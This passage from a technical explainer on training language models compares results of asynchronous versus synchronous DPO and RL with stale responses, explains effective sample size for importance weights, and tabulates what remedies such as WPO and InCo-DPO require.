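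In full asynchronous runs, responses that were one update old did no measurable harm. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 57.2% with both synchronous and asynchronous training, but asynchronous training took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a smaller model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training and 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. Lanchantin and colleagues' results on mathematics also suggest that DPO can tolerate some delay, though it tolerated less in their chat runs.

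Later work has mostly studied reinforcement learning for reasoning, where many algorithms correct stale responses with importance weights. The instability of those weights then returns. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, track it with the effective sample size, which is commonly defined as:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 100, the batch has an effective sample size of only about four equally weighted responses. One method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and it kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes tighter limits on how far the stalest tokens can move the policy.

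Other developers control the age of the data directly. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time a response takes to generate from the time it waits to be used. Discarding some of the stalest responses improved results on mathematics and kept most of the speed. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) schedules generation and training to overlap while keeping every response strictly on-policy.

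Some algorithms, however, work well with stale samples. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) describes an algorithm, designed for older samples, that equaled or beat GRPO, a common on-policy method, on competition mathematics and code. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports that a method that learns from a varied store of past responses outperformed online DPO. How much staleness is acceptable therefore depends heavily on the algorithm. But these studies mainly concern older samples from the model in training, so the results may not extend to text from unrelated models.

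### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | New labels | New responses | Extra training | Effect on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPO | No | No | No | Rare responses count less |
| Importance-weighted reward model | No | Only those PPO already generates | Retraining the reward model | Small when the weights are nearly equal |
| *InCo-DPO* | Yes, from a reward model | Yes, with openings from a stronger model | No | Keeps only the outside model's openings |
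| SFT on the chosen responses | No | No | One supervised stage | Keeps whole responses, but may worsen squeezing |
| Asynchronous training | Yes, throughout | Yes, throughout | No | Adds no outside responses |

Someone with a downloaded dataset and no judge can use only WPO or supervised training on the chosen responses. WPO takes less extra compute, because DPO already computes the token probabilities it needs. The two might also work well together, since supervised training would make the chosen responses more probable under the model, and WPO would then reduce their weight less. For a developer with a reward model and time to generate responses, the evidence is better for *InCo-DPO*, which beat on-policy DPO for both Llama-3 and Gemma. Asynchronous training mainly saves time for developers who have already decided to use the model's own responses.
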